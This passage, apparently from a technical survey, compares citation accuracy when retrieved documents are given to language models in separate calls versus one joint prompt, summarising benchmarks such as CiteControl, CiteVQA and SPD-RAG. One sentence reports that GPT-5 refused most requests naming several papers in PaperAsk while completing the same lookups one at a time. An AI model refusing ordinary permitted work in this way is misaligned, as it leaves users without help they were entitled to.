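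Other tests found a typical rate well above 3%. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models about things absent from the documents they had received. The best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and the median model about 25% of the time. Those prompts contained about 32,000 tokens, and most models did worse with longer ones, so the rates might be lower for a single short document. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 71.3% of unanswerable questions when given retrieved text, and GPT-5 mini on 70.3%. The remaining responses were not all false answers, because models sometimes rejected an assumption in the question.

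Because these results differ so much, developers need to measure the rate for their own model, prompt and documents. They can do this by pairing real questions with documents that don't answer them. If about 1,100 such calls produce no false answers, developers can be reasonably sure that the true rate is below one in 370.

### One source where several agree or disagree

Suppose ten documents date a coup to 28 March and an eleventh dates it to 29 March. Isolated calls return eleven findings, each labeled with the correct source, but no call can report the disagreement because each receives only one document. If the program then keeps only the reply with the highest score, as map-rerank does, the reader sees one date with one source. The label doesn't show whether the other ten documents agree with that date.

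A model that sees all the documents can cite several for one statement. In the study by Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, but tests with altered documents showed that some of those citations mean little.

Setiawan cites an estimate that roughly a quarter of text sets retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Putting the documents in one prompt doesn't ensure that the model will mention the conflict. When *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models contradictory evidence, many relied on a single source without checking it against the others, though Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency every time. Isolated calls at least record each document's claims before any model chooses between them, as long as the program keeps all the findings.

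Even a full list of sources can make a fact look better established than it is. If eight news sites printed the same agency report, the program will attach eight correct labels to a single account.

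## How citations go wrong when documents share a prompt

In a joint prompt, the model generates the citation as well as the answer. After it writes "28 March 2004" in reply to the coup question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A full stop would end the sentence without a citation, and an opening bracket would start one. If the model writes the bracket, it must then generate a document number, and after "[4]" it must either stop or open another bracket to cite [2]. It can therefore cite nothing, cite the wrong document, or stop before citing [2].

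### What happens inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, chooses between a citation bracket and a full stop. Each prompt contained a one-sentence document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a question about the capital of Uganda, and the start of an answer. They ran every prompt twice, once with the right document and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying the values at some point in the network makes the citation appear or disappear, that point influences the decision.

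One such point was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name there as already mentioned in the document. Components in the middle layers then add further checks. Disrupting just one of them could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but none could reliably produce a citation on its own.

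The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. This would be surprising if the model cited a document because it took the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision relies heavily on matching names and may happen in parallel with producing the answer instead of following from it.

The experiment only partly supports this. The irrelevant documents contained neither the right name nor the right answer, so it is unclear what the model would do with a document that has only the right name, such as one about Uganda's climate. The study also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may share more components than the study found.

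The study also covers only one small model, and the experiment used prompts with one document, so the model had only one citation number to choose. The results help explain whether the model cites, but not much about why it would write [3] instead of [2]. Van Dort and Heuss also tested the same components on 6,808 multi-hop questions with several documents each. Strengthening the components by 30% raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124. The components evidently matter there too, but 124 is less than 2% of the questions. The strict scoring rejected citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1".

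### CiteControl: twenty short documents

The same Llama model does far better on CiteControl, the benchmark that Buchmann and Gurevych built to find which kinds of questions lead to bad citations. They tested 18 models on four sets of questions, with about 20 documents in each prompt and three worked examples of the citation format.

| Set | Documents | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Paragraphs of about 84 words, many from the same text | One paragraph that contains the answer word for word |
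| BoolQ-M | Paragraphs of about 96 words, with invented names | One paragraph that settles a yes/no question |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia paragraphs of about 82 words | A chain of facts from two to four paragraphs |
| NeoQA | Invented news articles of about 283 words | Two articles, either for a chain of facts or for the time between two events |

Recall again covers only correctly answered questions, and the score includes one more citation than the question requires. A model that cites a wrong paragraph first and the right one second can therefore still get full recall on a single-source question.

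| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5% | 96.1% | 40.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

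Choosing the wrong document is mainly a problem for very small models. Llama-3.2-1B answered about 1,300 of the RepliQA questions correctly, but it cited nothing for 98 of them and the wrong paragraphs for another 674. Almost every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 97% on both single-source sets. GPT-5.2 made no citation errors in about 3,700 correct answers, which suggests a true error rate below one in 1,200 on questions like these.

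All the models did worse when the answer needed several sources. Size alone did not fix this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored lower on MuSiQue than the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.2's 87.0% also overstates how often a reader could verify the whole answer. Buchmann and Gurevych found that 504 of its correct answers on MuSiQue (about 30%) and 138 on NeoQA (about 12%) did not cite at least one needed paragraph.

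GPT-5.2 made all 642 of its errors on questions that need more than one source, where isolated calls help least.

However, that result comes from answers that average one to six words and need only a single set of citations, while a real report may contain dozens of statements. Buchmann and Gurevych also tested some open models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles with somewhat longer answers. An automatic judge rated only 63.5% of Qwen3-32B's answers as supported by their citations, whereas the model's recall on RepliQA was 99.8%. The two figures measure different things, and the QASPER figure includes wrong answers. Sending each document in a separate call would have made no difference on QASPER, because all the paragraphs in a prompt come from one article.

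### The missing second source

When GPT-5.2 failed on MuSiQue, it gave one citation too few on average, and 89% of the citations it gave were correct. The missing paragraph is usually one from earlier in the chain. In the coup example, that means citing [4] and leaving out [2].

Buchmann and Gurevych suspect that when one document contains the exact answer, models tend to cite it and leave out the other document. This would explain why most models had higher recall on NeoQA's questions about the time between two events, where neither article states the answer, than on its two-step questions, where one article does. But models don't seem to choose citations only by looking for the answer's words, since most cite the right paragraph in BoolQ-M even though the word "yes" doesn't identify a particular one.

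The name matching in Llama-3.1-8B can't be the whole explanation either, because document [2] shares the name "DR Congo" with the question, which should make the model more likely to cite it.

A model might also skip [2] because it remembers the capital from training. On MuSiQue, Buchmann and Gurevych found better citation recall on questions that the models could answer without any documents, though they had expected such knowledge to make citations worse. Those questions may be easier, so the result doesn't rule out memory as a cause, but it doesn't support the idea that memory causes most of the omissions.

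Some answers have no citation. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that this happened most often with yes/no questions. Their two models tended to give the verdict first and cite something only a sentence or two later. One of them, Qwen3-8B, cited the right paragraph for 99.8% of its correct yes/no answers in CiteControl, which asked for one word and a citation. The format of the answer therefore probably matters more than the type of question.

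### CiteVQA: long documents as page images

Near-perfect citation of single sources does not carry over to long documents. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs that average 41 pages. The models had to give the page and draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. To decide which items were essential, Ma and colleagues hid them one at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. Evidence recall is the share of essential items that a model's boxes matched closely enough.

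About half of the questions came with one document. The rest came with several, and the evidence was in either one of them or more than one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, had the most trouble when the evidence was in more than one document.

| Evidence recall | One document | Several, one needed | Several needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.5% | 42.1% | 39.5% |
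| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.2% | 6.2% | 8.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell when the task required several documents, but not when the prompt just included extra ones. That fits the pattern in CiteControl. GPT-5.4's recall fell by ten points when the prompt included extra documents, even though the task required only one, and it fell no further when the task required several. Isolated calls might therefore prevent some of GPT-5.4's errors.

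Part of this could come from errors in drawing boxes, which don't affect page recall because it only measures whether a model cited the right page. GPT-5.4's page recall was 88.5% when it received one document and 79.9% when it received several but needed only one, while Gemini's rose slightly, from 88.8% to 91.5%. The two models therefore still differ on this measure. However, each group contained different questions, and some may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the number of documents. The inputs also differed, since Gemini received the PDF files and GPT-5.4 received images of the pages.

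Even with just one document, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 31% of the essential items in the table's results, and a label naming the document would not have helped a reader find them in 41 pages. Ma and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that requires both a correct answer and good evidence. GPT-5.4 gave slightly better answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored 59.0 on it, compared with Gemini's 76.0. Imprecise boxes accounted for at most 5% of any model's failures on this score, while citations to the wrong page or the wrong item on the page accounted for 35% to 52%. Most of the remaining failures were wrong answers.

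### A preference for early documents

Models may also favour documents near the start of the prompt. In the study by Yeginbergen and colleagues, each question in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two. An even spread would have been 40%.

This may have little to do with position. Yeginbergen and colleagues do not report shuffling the documents, so the most useful ones may have come first. The documents came from the dataset's lists of relevant papers, so a citation to the first can be sound. In that case, the reader still misses the later papers that say the same thing or add to it. Both models were fairly small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

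One of them, Qwen3-8B, can find answers further down a prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 20 documents, placing the one with the answer in five different positions. Its accuracy on English questions varied by only 3.5 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's by 2.1. The study measured the accuracy of answers, not citations, but its result makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B simply overlooked the last three BioASQ documents.

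Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, separated the effect of a page's position from that of its quality more directly. When GPT-5.4 searched the web to answer everyday questions, it cited 85.1% of the pages listed first in the search results and 42.8% of those listed fifth. Search engines put better pages first, so this gap could partly reflect quality. To control for that, they picked 113 pairs in which both pages came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and had the model write the answer again.

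The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 15 points. In a second test with 56 other pairs, the effect was zero. Most of the original 42-point gap therefore probably came from the quality of the pages and the searches that found them. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated some of the prompts unchanged, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed, so a citation that disappears after a single swap of two documents is weak evidence that their order matters.

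*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) found a stronger effect in 252,000 trials with six models and two documents at a time. Position and relevance were the two biggest influences on which source a model cited first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the swapping experiment, because GPT-5.4's answers typically contained 29 citations to six different pages, so a page that was no longer cited first could still be cited later.

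Giving each document its own call removes document order from the prompt. The merge step can reintroduce an order if another model reads the findings as a list.

### Similar sources and blended facts

When two documents support the same fact, which one the model cites can depend on layout. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one page of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists, with the same facts in both. The structured version received on average half a citation more per answer, and the other page in the pair lost almost no citations. In one case, two pages from the same publisher both stated that a passport must be valid for six months. The model never cited the first page when it was in prose, but cited it three or four times when it had headings and lists.

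A reader who follows either citation finds the rule, so confusing the two does little harm. Confusing similar sources does more harm when they differ. Ma and colleagues asked about the hourly rates in a contract's optional extension years. GPT-5.4 correctly gave $170 for a technical lead in the first year, but cited a different price table in which the figure was $145. A reader who checks the citation would conclude that the correct answer is wrong. Both tables were in the same contract, so an isolated call would have attached the right document label but would not have prevented this error. Requiring every number in the answer to appear in the quote would have caught it.

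The model can also blend two sources into one false statement, as in the LangChain run that credited Breyer with support Biden had attributed to Jackson. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) suggests that this becomes more common as answers draw on more sources. In its tests of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, OpenAI's models gave the most citations and were 39% to 59% accurate in a fact check, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77%. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix up facts or attach them to the wrong source.

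It did not test that explanation, and models from different companies differ in many other ways. The figures also don't distinguish facts the model blended from facts it misread. Giving each document its own call would rule out blending between documents, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors that would prevent.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare citation quality in isolated calls and joint prompts using the same model, questions and documents. The studies above either used only joint prompts or also changed something else.

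Ma and colleagues took the questions that came with several documents, only one of which mattered, and tested four Qwen models again with the other documents removed. The answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points out of 100, with the largest gain for the smallest model. But they did not report how the citations changed. They also knew which document to keep, whereas a real system would have to send all of them and deal with false answers from the irrelevant ones.

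*PaperAsk* (2025) compared single and combined requests by asking chatbots to look up reference entries for scientific papers. GPT-5 refused 66% of the requests that named several papers, but succeeded when asked about the same papers one at a time. Gemini tended to invent entries instead. However, the models had to find these papers on the web, so the failures may come from the search and be weak evidence about documents already in the prompt.

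A proper test would run each question with the documents in one prompt and again in separate calls, and score the citations against the same list of evidence. It would need single-source and multi-source questions, short and long documents, and several runs of each prompt, because citations often change by chance. It would also need to count every false finding from an irrelevant document as a wrong citation. Otherwise separate calls would look better than they are, because their labels always name the document in the call.

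Such a test could easily favour joint prompting for a model like GPT-5.2 on short documents. GPT-5.2's recall on single-source questions is already 100%, so isolated calls can't improve it and may add false findings from irrelevant documents. Isolated calls could help more with long PDFs, where GPT-5.4's recall fell ten points when other documents shared the prompt, and with the smallest models, which often choose the wrong paragraph even when their answer is right.

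## Questions that no single document can answer

In the coup question, document [4] is what Buchmann and Gurevych call explicit evidence, because it contains the date. Document [2], which gives Kinshasa as the capital of DR Congo, is implicit evidence, because the answer depends on it but doesn't appear in it. A model can easily miss implicit evidence when it reads each document in a separate call.

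### The coup question in separate calls

Suppose a program sends each of the four documents in its own call and asks when a coup took place in the capital of DR Congo. In the call with [2], the model finds no mention of a coup, so it returns "not found in this document". The program discards that reply and so loses the fact, given in [2], that Kinshasa is the capital.

In the call with [4], the model finds a coup in Kinshasa, but nothing in the prompt identifies Kinshasa as the capital. If the model supplies that fact from parametric memory, it returns the right date, but the label [4] covers only part of the evidence. A model that strictly follows the instruction to use only the document should return "not found" too. The system then has no answer, although the search retrieved both facts it needed.

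The model can't recall a country's capital if the country is invented. Suppose [2] gives Marvek as the capital of Ostrenia, and [4] reports a coup in Marvek on 28 March 2004. In a call that contains only [4], the model could guess that Marvek is the capital, since coups often happen in capitals. But if [3] reports a coup in the Ostrenian city of Dorvan in 1997, the model has just as much reason to guess that Dorvan is the capital when it reads [3] in a separate call. The program then receives two dates and can't tell which is right. With all four documents in one prompt, the model can read the capital in [2] and pick the date in [4]. Internal company documents often pose the same problem, because they refer to projects, people and offices that do not appear in any training data.

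*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much memory helps models answer multi-hop questions. The researchers built two collections of documents with the same sentences and facts but different names. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, keeps his name in one and becomes Caleb Ardent in the other. They asked six models the same 1,200 questions in both versions. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with the real names and almost zero with the invented ones. When one prompt contained ten documents, including all the needed ones, the models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Evidently, they could connect the facts without help from memory when all the needed documents were in the same prompt.

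The study did not test isolated calls, but it suggests that tests with famous names overstate how well such calls work, because the model can use what it learned in training to fill in a link missing from the prompt. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B scores above 26 on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions with no documents. Developers who work with private documents therefore need to test on those documents.

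### When separate findings are enough

Splitting loses nothing if the answer can be written as:

answer = g(h(d₁), h(d₂), …, h(dₙ))

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, h is the short finding that a call writes about one document without seeing the others, and g is the merge step. Both h and g may depend on the question. A question that meets this condition is decomposable. The finding must be short because a call could otherwise copy out its whole document, which would make the merge step equivalent to joint prompting.

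*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) states the general limit with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. The paper's argument, in slightly different notation, is:

I(Y; D) ≥ I(Y; H)

Y is the correct answer, D is the full set of documents, and H is the set of findings a model writes from them. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The findings can't contain more information about the answer than the documents they come from, so I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; D). The two sides are equal if the findings keep everything that bears on the answer. An ideal reader therefore never does better with the findings than with the documents. Real models often read long prompts badly, so separate calls can still work better in practice.

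The coup question can be split across calls if the model is asked in each call to report relevant facts instead of answering the question. These facts are any coup, with its place and date, and any statement about which city is the capital. The calls then return "capital: Kinshasa" from [2] and "coup in Kinshasa, 28 March 2004" from [4], which the merge step can join.

This works because [4] mentions only one coup. If it gave the date of the latest coup in each of 500 cities, the finding would have to include all 500, since nothing in the model's input would show which city matters. Longer chains are harder still. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) uses questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" A document that names Paula as Mary's boss has no visible connection to this question until another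 document identifies Mary as George's friend.

Common tasks differ in how well they meet the condition:

| Task | Example | What each call should return | Are short findings enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What was the company's revenue? | The figure, or "not found" | Yes |
| Listing | Which drugs did these trials test? | Every drug in the document | Yes, if each list is short |
| Counting | How many companies have more than 10 million shares? | The company's name and number of shares | Yes |
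| Comparison | Which company has the highest non-current assets? | The figure with its unit and date | Yes |
| Conflict detection | Do the reports agree on the date of the coup? | The date in that report | Yes, if the question names the fact |
| Grouping | Which companies have fewer than 10 million shares, and which have more? | The number of shares | Yes, if the question defines the groups |
| Multi-hop chain | When was there a coup in the capital? | Every fact that could be a link | Only if few facts could be links |

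Finding any contradiction between the documents is much harder than answering a question about one date, because any claim in one document might conflict with a claim in another. Grouping is also harder when the groups aren't defined in advance and have to come from the documents themselves. If a user asks for the main themes of 200 complaints, one call may return "late delivery" and another "courier problems", because neither call has access to the other's output.

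Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved a related result about agents, meaning copies of a model that each hold part of the input and exchange one-token messages. Looking up a value takes a fixed number of messages, however many agents share the input. Tracking a state that changes step by step takes about one message per agent. Following a chain of k links can take about k messages in sequence, because each lookup needs the result of the one before, and adding agents doesn't shorten the sequence. This result is for the worst case, in which the links are spread among different agents, and it assumes short messages, since an agent that could send its whole document would need only one message.

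### Rewording the question for each call

Separate calls can fail to answer a question simply because each call returns the wrong information. Suppose a user wants the second-smallest number across two documents. One contains 3, 5 and 40, and the other contains 8 and 12. If each call returns its smallest number, the merge step receives 3 and 8 and picks 8, but the right answer is 5. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the merge step receives 3, 5, 8 and 12 and picks 5. This always works because the second-smallest number overall must be among the two smallest in its own document.

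To find an average price across documents, each call should return the sum and the number of prices in its document. If one document has two prices that average $10 and another has eight that average $20, the average of the two averages is $15, but the true average is $18. To count the different items across documents, each call should return the items' names, because two documents may mention the same item.

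Words such as "cheapest", "first" and "unusual" can require a comparison across documents even when a question seems to be about only one. A model with one study in its prompt can't determine whether a drop-out rate of 30% is unusual for the collection, but it may answer anyway by comparing the rate with others in the same study or in its training data. Each call should extract only the rate, and the merge step should make the comparison.

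Sometimes the finding has to describe a change. Suppose one contract amendment raises a monthly fee by 10% and a later one adds $50, but neither states the fee. The calls can return "multiply by 1.1" and "add 50", each with its date, and code can apply them in date order to the fee in the original contract. A fee of $1,000 becomes $1,150. The dates are necessary because applying the changes in the reverse order would give $1,155.

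This kind of rewording cannot give an exact median from short findings, because almost any number in a document could be the middle one overall. Each call would have to return nearly all the numbers in its document.

### SPD-RAG: one agent per document

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) tests a system built on this kind of rewording. A coordinator model turns the user's question into a list of facts to extract, without seeing the documents or even their names. A separate model, called an agent, searches each document for those facts. Each agent reports "Found" with the evidence, or "Not found in this document", without seeing the other agents' findings. A final model then combines the reports. In terms of the condition above, the coordinator chooses h and the final model acts as g.

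The test questions came from Loong, a benchmark built from financial reports, legal cases and academic papers (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Leave No Document Behind*). The counting, comparison and grouping examples in the table of tasks are based on its questions. Akay and colleagues used the 102 longest questions in English, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of documents. They compared SPD-RAG with joint prompting, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents at once. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

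| Task | Questions | Joint prompting | SPD-RAG | Perfect answers, joint | Perfect answers, SPD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a fact | 27 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 15 | 12 |
| Comparison | 15 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Clustering (grouping) | 49 | 67.1 | 57.2 | 7 | 2 |
| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 32 | 19 |

SPD-RAG cost $0.103 per question and joint prompting cost $0.273. The average scores include partial credit, so the score gap between the two methods looks smaller there than in the last two columns. *Realize What Matters* (2026), which also uses Loong, counts only perfect answers as correct. By that standard, joint prompting answered 31% of the questions correctly and SPD-RAG 19%.

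The results seem to fit the condition, with almost no loss on comparison questions and the largest loss on chain questions. But there were only 11 chain questions, and the split was not the only difference between the two systems. SPD-RAG used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, to read the documents. That model read only excerpts, with up to five searches per document and five passages of about 1,000 tokens from each search.

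These differences may matter a lot. SPD-RAG lost 12.4 points on locating a fact, even though such a question needs only one document and splitting should not lower the score. The loss must come from the weaker model, missed excerpts, poor extraction tasks or mistakes in the final step. SPD-RAG lost 16.8 points on chains, only 4.4 more, so most of that loss could have the same causes.

The cheaper model also accounts for most of the saving. SPD-RAG processed 23% fewer input tokens than joint prompting but cost 62% less.

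### Why the citation questions went badly

SPD-RAG trailed joint prompting mainly on questions about academic papers, which account for about three-quarters of its total shortfall. On the 40 questions about papers, joint prompting scored 78.8 and SPD-RAG scored 60.0. On the 62 questions about financial reports, joint prompting scored 61.0 and SPD-RAG scored 56.9.

Wang and colleagues wrote only two kinds of question about papers, both about citations. One names a paper and asks which of the others it cites and which cite it. The other asks for the longest chain in which each paper cites the one before. Akay and colleagues instead describe the paper questions as requiring facts from abstracts, methods, results and appendices.

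SPD-RAG's design makes these questions unnecessarily hard. Each agent works without the titles of the other papers, so it can't identify which entries in a reference list matter and has to return the whole list, which may be very long. If every call included the titles along with the question, the agent could return only the matching entries, such as "cites papers 3 and 7". Code could then find the longest citation chain. Loong classes this task as a chain of reasoning, but it can be split into separate calls if each prompt includes the titles.

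The financial questions suit SPD-RAG much better because of how Wang and colleagues wrote them. They chose hundreds of attributes, such as total shares outstanding, had GPT-4o extract the values from each report, and then wrote the questions from those values. They had therefore already found an h and a g for every such question.

All the questions about locating facts and comparing values used financial reports, so the other 20 financial questions were about grouping companies or following a figure over time. The published averages imply that joint prompting scored about 40 on these 20 questions and SPD-RAG scored between 44 and 45. Twenty questions are too few to show that SPD-RAG was better. They give no sign that splitting the documents hurts grouping by a known figure, and the loss on clustering came from the citation questions.

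*DocSage* (2026) gives further evidence that the choice of fields matters. Its system first decides which fields to extract from the documents and then fills them in. On Loong, removing that first step lowered performance more than removing any other, especially on the chain and clustering tasks.

SPD-RAG did far better than ordinary RAG, in which a search over all the documents fetched a limited number of passages for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary RAG scored 33.0 overall, 15.4 on clustering and 14.8 on chains, at $0.080 per question. Its main weakness was probably that it missed some documents entirely. When Wang and colleagues tested searches on Loong's financial questions, even those that returned 50 passages found something from every document no more than 64% of the time. SPD-RAG assigns an agent to each document, so it examines all of them.

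### Relevance filters that discard half an answer

Many RAG systems use a model to judge each fetched document separately and discard those that seem irrelevant before another model writes the answer. Like an isolated call, this filter can miss a document's relevance when it depends on another document, even if all the documents it keeps go into one prompt.

In *Faithful in Steps* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Ru and colleagues tested such a filter on questions about texts and images. The filter improved citations whether a question needed one step or several. Answers improved on one-step questions but got worse on those that needed several steps, which the researchers take as a sign that the filter had removed documents the answer needed.

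One example question asks for the hair colour of the actor who voices the girl mammoth in an *Ice Age* film. The actor is Keke Palmer, but a model without that information would classify a photograph of her as irrelevant. A question about which of two films came out first can also fail, even though neither release date is needed to find the other. Each document gives only one of the dates, so a strict filter may reject both.

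The "not found in this document" status is the same kind of filter. Adding a third status for documents that contain part of an answer would probably keep the capital in [2]. It would help less with a document from the middle of a long chain, which may share no names with the question.

Liu, Ru and colleagues break the question into smaller ones and judge each document against all of them. On MMQA, one of their test sets, the answers from a version without extra training contained 46.7% of the keywords in the correct answers, compared with 45.9% for the ordinary filter. The share of answers supported by their citations rose more, from 48.1% to 53.8%. On WebQA, another test set, the keyword share rose from 57.6% to 61.0% and the share of supported answers from 39.0% to 56.8%. This version also ran a new search for each smaller question, so the gains can't all be attributed to the better filter.

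### Follow-up rounds

A program can also answer a chain one link at a time, using each finding to write the next question:

```
Round 1    question:   Which city is the capital of DR Congo?
           finding A:  Kinshasa           source: [2]

Round 2    question:   When did a coup take place in Kinshasa?
                       (uses finding A)
           finding B:  28 March 2004      source: [4], depends on A

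Result     28 March 2004                  sources: [2] and [4]
```

Every call still contains only one document, and the method works just as well for Marvek. However, it requires more calls and takes longer. A chain of k links over n documents takes k × n calls in k rounds, so the coup question needs eight calls instead of the four in a single round. Placing the document before the question in each prompt lets prompt caching reduce the cost of later rounds.

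A mistake in one round also spoils every later one. If each round succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of four links succeeds about 81% of the time and a chain of eight about 66%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this kind of method on two Llama models, using made-up facts about bosses and friends. They compared it with majority voting, in which several copies of the model each read all the facts and the most common answer is chosen. Follow-up rounds generally did better, and their lead grew as the chains got longer. Voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains tested, which had four links. The researchers suggest that on these chains the risk of an error in some round outweighed the difficulty of finding facts in a longer text.

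A round can also return more than one finding. Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, so a question about a coup in its capital may return both cities from documents of different ages. The program then has to run the second question for each city and keep the two chains separate, or use the dates to decide which city was the capital at the time of the coup.

Gu and colleagues found that repeated searching helped with invented names. Compared with no documents, a single search widened the gap between real and invented names by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between reasoning and searching, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than with no documents, mainly because the search found more of the needed documents. The models read the fetched documents together, so the result supports follow-up questions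 but doesn't test isolated calls.

Follow-up rounds can find a median. The program picks a number and asks each call how many values in its document are below that number. The total shows whether the median is higher or lower, and the program picks again. For whole numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 rounds, and each call returns a single count per round.

The label on the last call no longer covers everything the answer depends on. The word "Kinshasa" in the second question came from [2], so citing [4] alone would repeat the error of the original isolated call. The program has to store each finding together with the earlier findings used in the question that produced it. It can do this with a fixed rule, because the program itself inserts those findings into the question. If another model writes the question, the program should record every finding that model received.

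### Notes passed from call to call

The other common remedy is to read the documents in sequence and pass notes along, as LangChain's refine method does with a draft answer. Joo, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Agents*, describe a version called Chain-of-Agents with the formula:

zᵢ = W(cᵢ, zᵢ₋₁, q)

W is the model, q is the question, cᵢ is the current piece of text, zᵢ₋₁ is the notes from the previous call, and zᵢ is the updated notes. In a last call, the model answers the question from the final notes.

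Reading order matters. If the model reads [2] first, it can note that Kinshasa is the capital and recognise that the coup is relevant when it reaches [4]. If it reads [4] first, it has to note a coup in a city that may be irrelevant. With hundreds of such facts, the notes either grow very long or omit the one that matters.

Joo and colleagues compared this fixed order with their own method, which sorts the text into groups by topic. Within each group, it chooses the next piece by comparing the question with the notes so far and the remaining text. They tested both on three sets of multi-hop questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. The scores measure how closely the words of each answer match those of the correct answer.

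| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all text in one prompt | 64.0 | 47.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1, notes in fixed order | 46.6 | 56.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1, notes in chosen order | 46.6 | 59.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3, all text in one prompt | 59.1 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3, notes in fixed order | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3, notes in chosen order | 57.9 | 63.4 | 36.8 |

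Passing notes from call to call in a fixed order did much worse than a single prompt on MuSiQue, where some reasoning chains have four links, but choosing the order recovered most of the loss. On 2WikiMultihopQA, passing notes beat a single prompt for both models. Each of these calls could hold up to 8,000 tokens, so the sequences were short. When Joo and colleagues cut the limit to 2,000 tokens, Llama's fixed-order score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 56.4 to 32.0. They suggest that long sequences of notes lose information from the early calls.

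Passing notes takes fewer calls than follow-up rounds but makes the source of an answer much harder to pin down. For a two-link question over 20 documents, leaving out any final merge or answer call, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Calls | Calls that must run in sequence | Documents that could have shaped the last finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated calls, one round | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-up rounds | 40 | 2 | 2 |
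| Notes passed along | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The figure of two for follow-up rounds applies when the second question contains only one earlier finding. With notes, every document read so far could have affected the text. A model that rewrites the notes in each call can also drop a label or attach it to the wrong fact.

A program can limit the damage by keeping the notes as a numbered list that the model may add to but not rewrite. The program labels each entry with the document supplied in the call that produced it, and the model lists the earlier entries it used. That list can be wrong, just like a citation in a joint prompt, so the program should also record every entry the model saw. The model's list gives readers a short set of documents to check, and the program's record shows which other documents could have influenced the answer.

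## Merging separate answers without losing their sources

Separate calls give a program findings with reliable source labels, but most users want one answer. Where the system combines the findings determines what happens to the labels.

| Where the join happens | What the reader receives | What becomes of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | One row per document | Each label stays as the program wrote it |
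| In code | A shorter list, or a count | Each entry keeps the labels of all its findings |
| In a further model call | Connected prose | The model chooses a label for each sentence |
| In the probabilities of the answer | One answer | The program can calculate each document's share |
| Inside the model | One answer | The model has to write the citation itself |

### Tables, lists and counts

The simplest way to present the answers is a table with one row per document, showing the answer, the quote and the source. No model handles the findings after the separate calls, so a model can't attach a source to the wrong answer. A table works well when the reader wants to compare documents, for example the drop-out rates in 20 drug trials. It should include the number of "not found" replies, because a reader who sees eight rates needs to know that the other 12 calls found none. With 200 documents,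 though, the reader has to do most of the merging.

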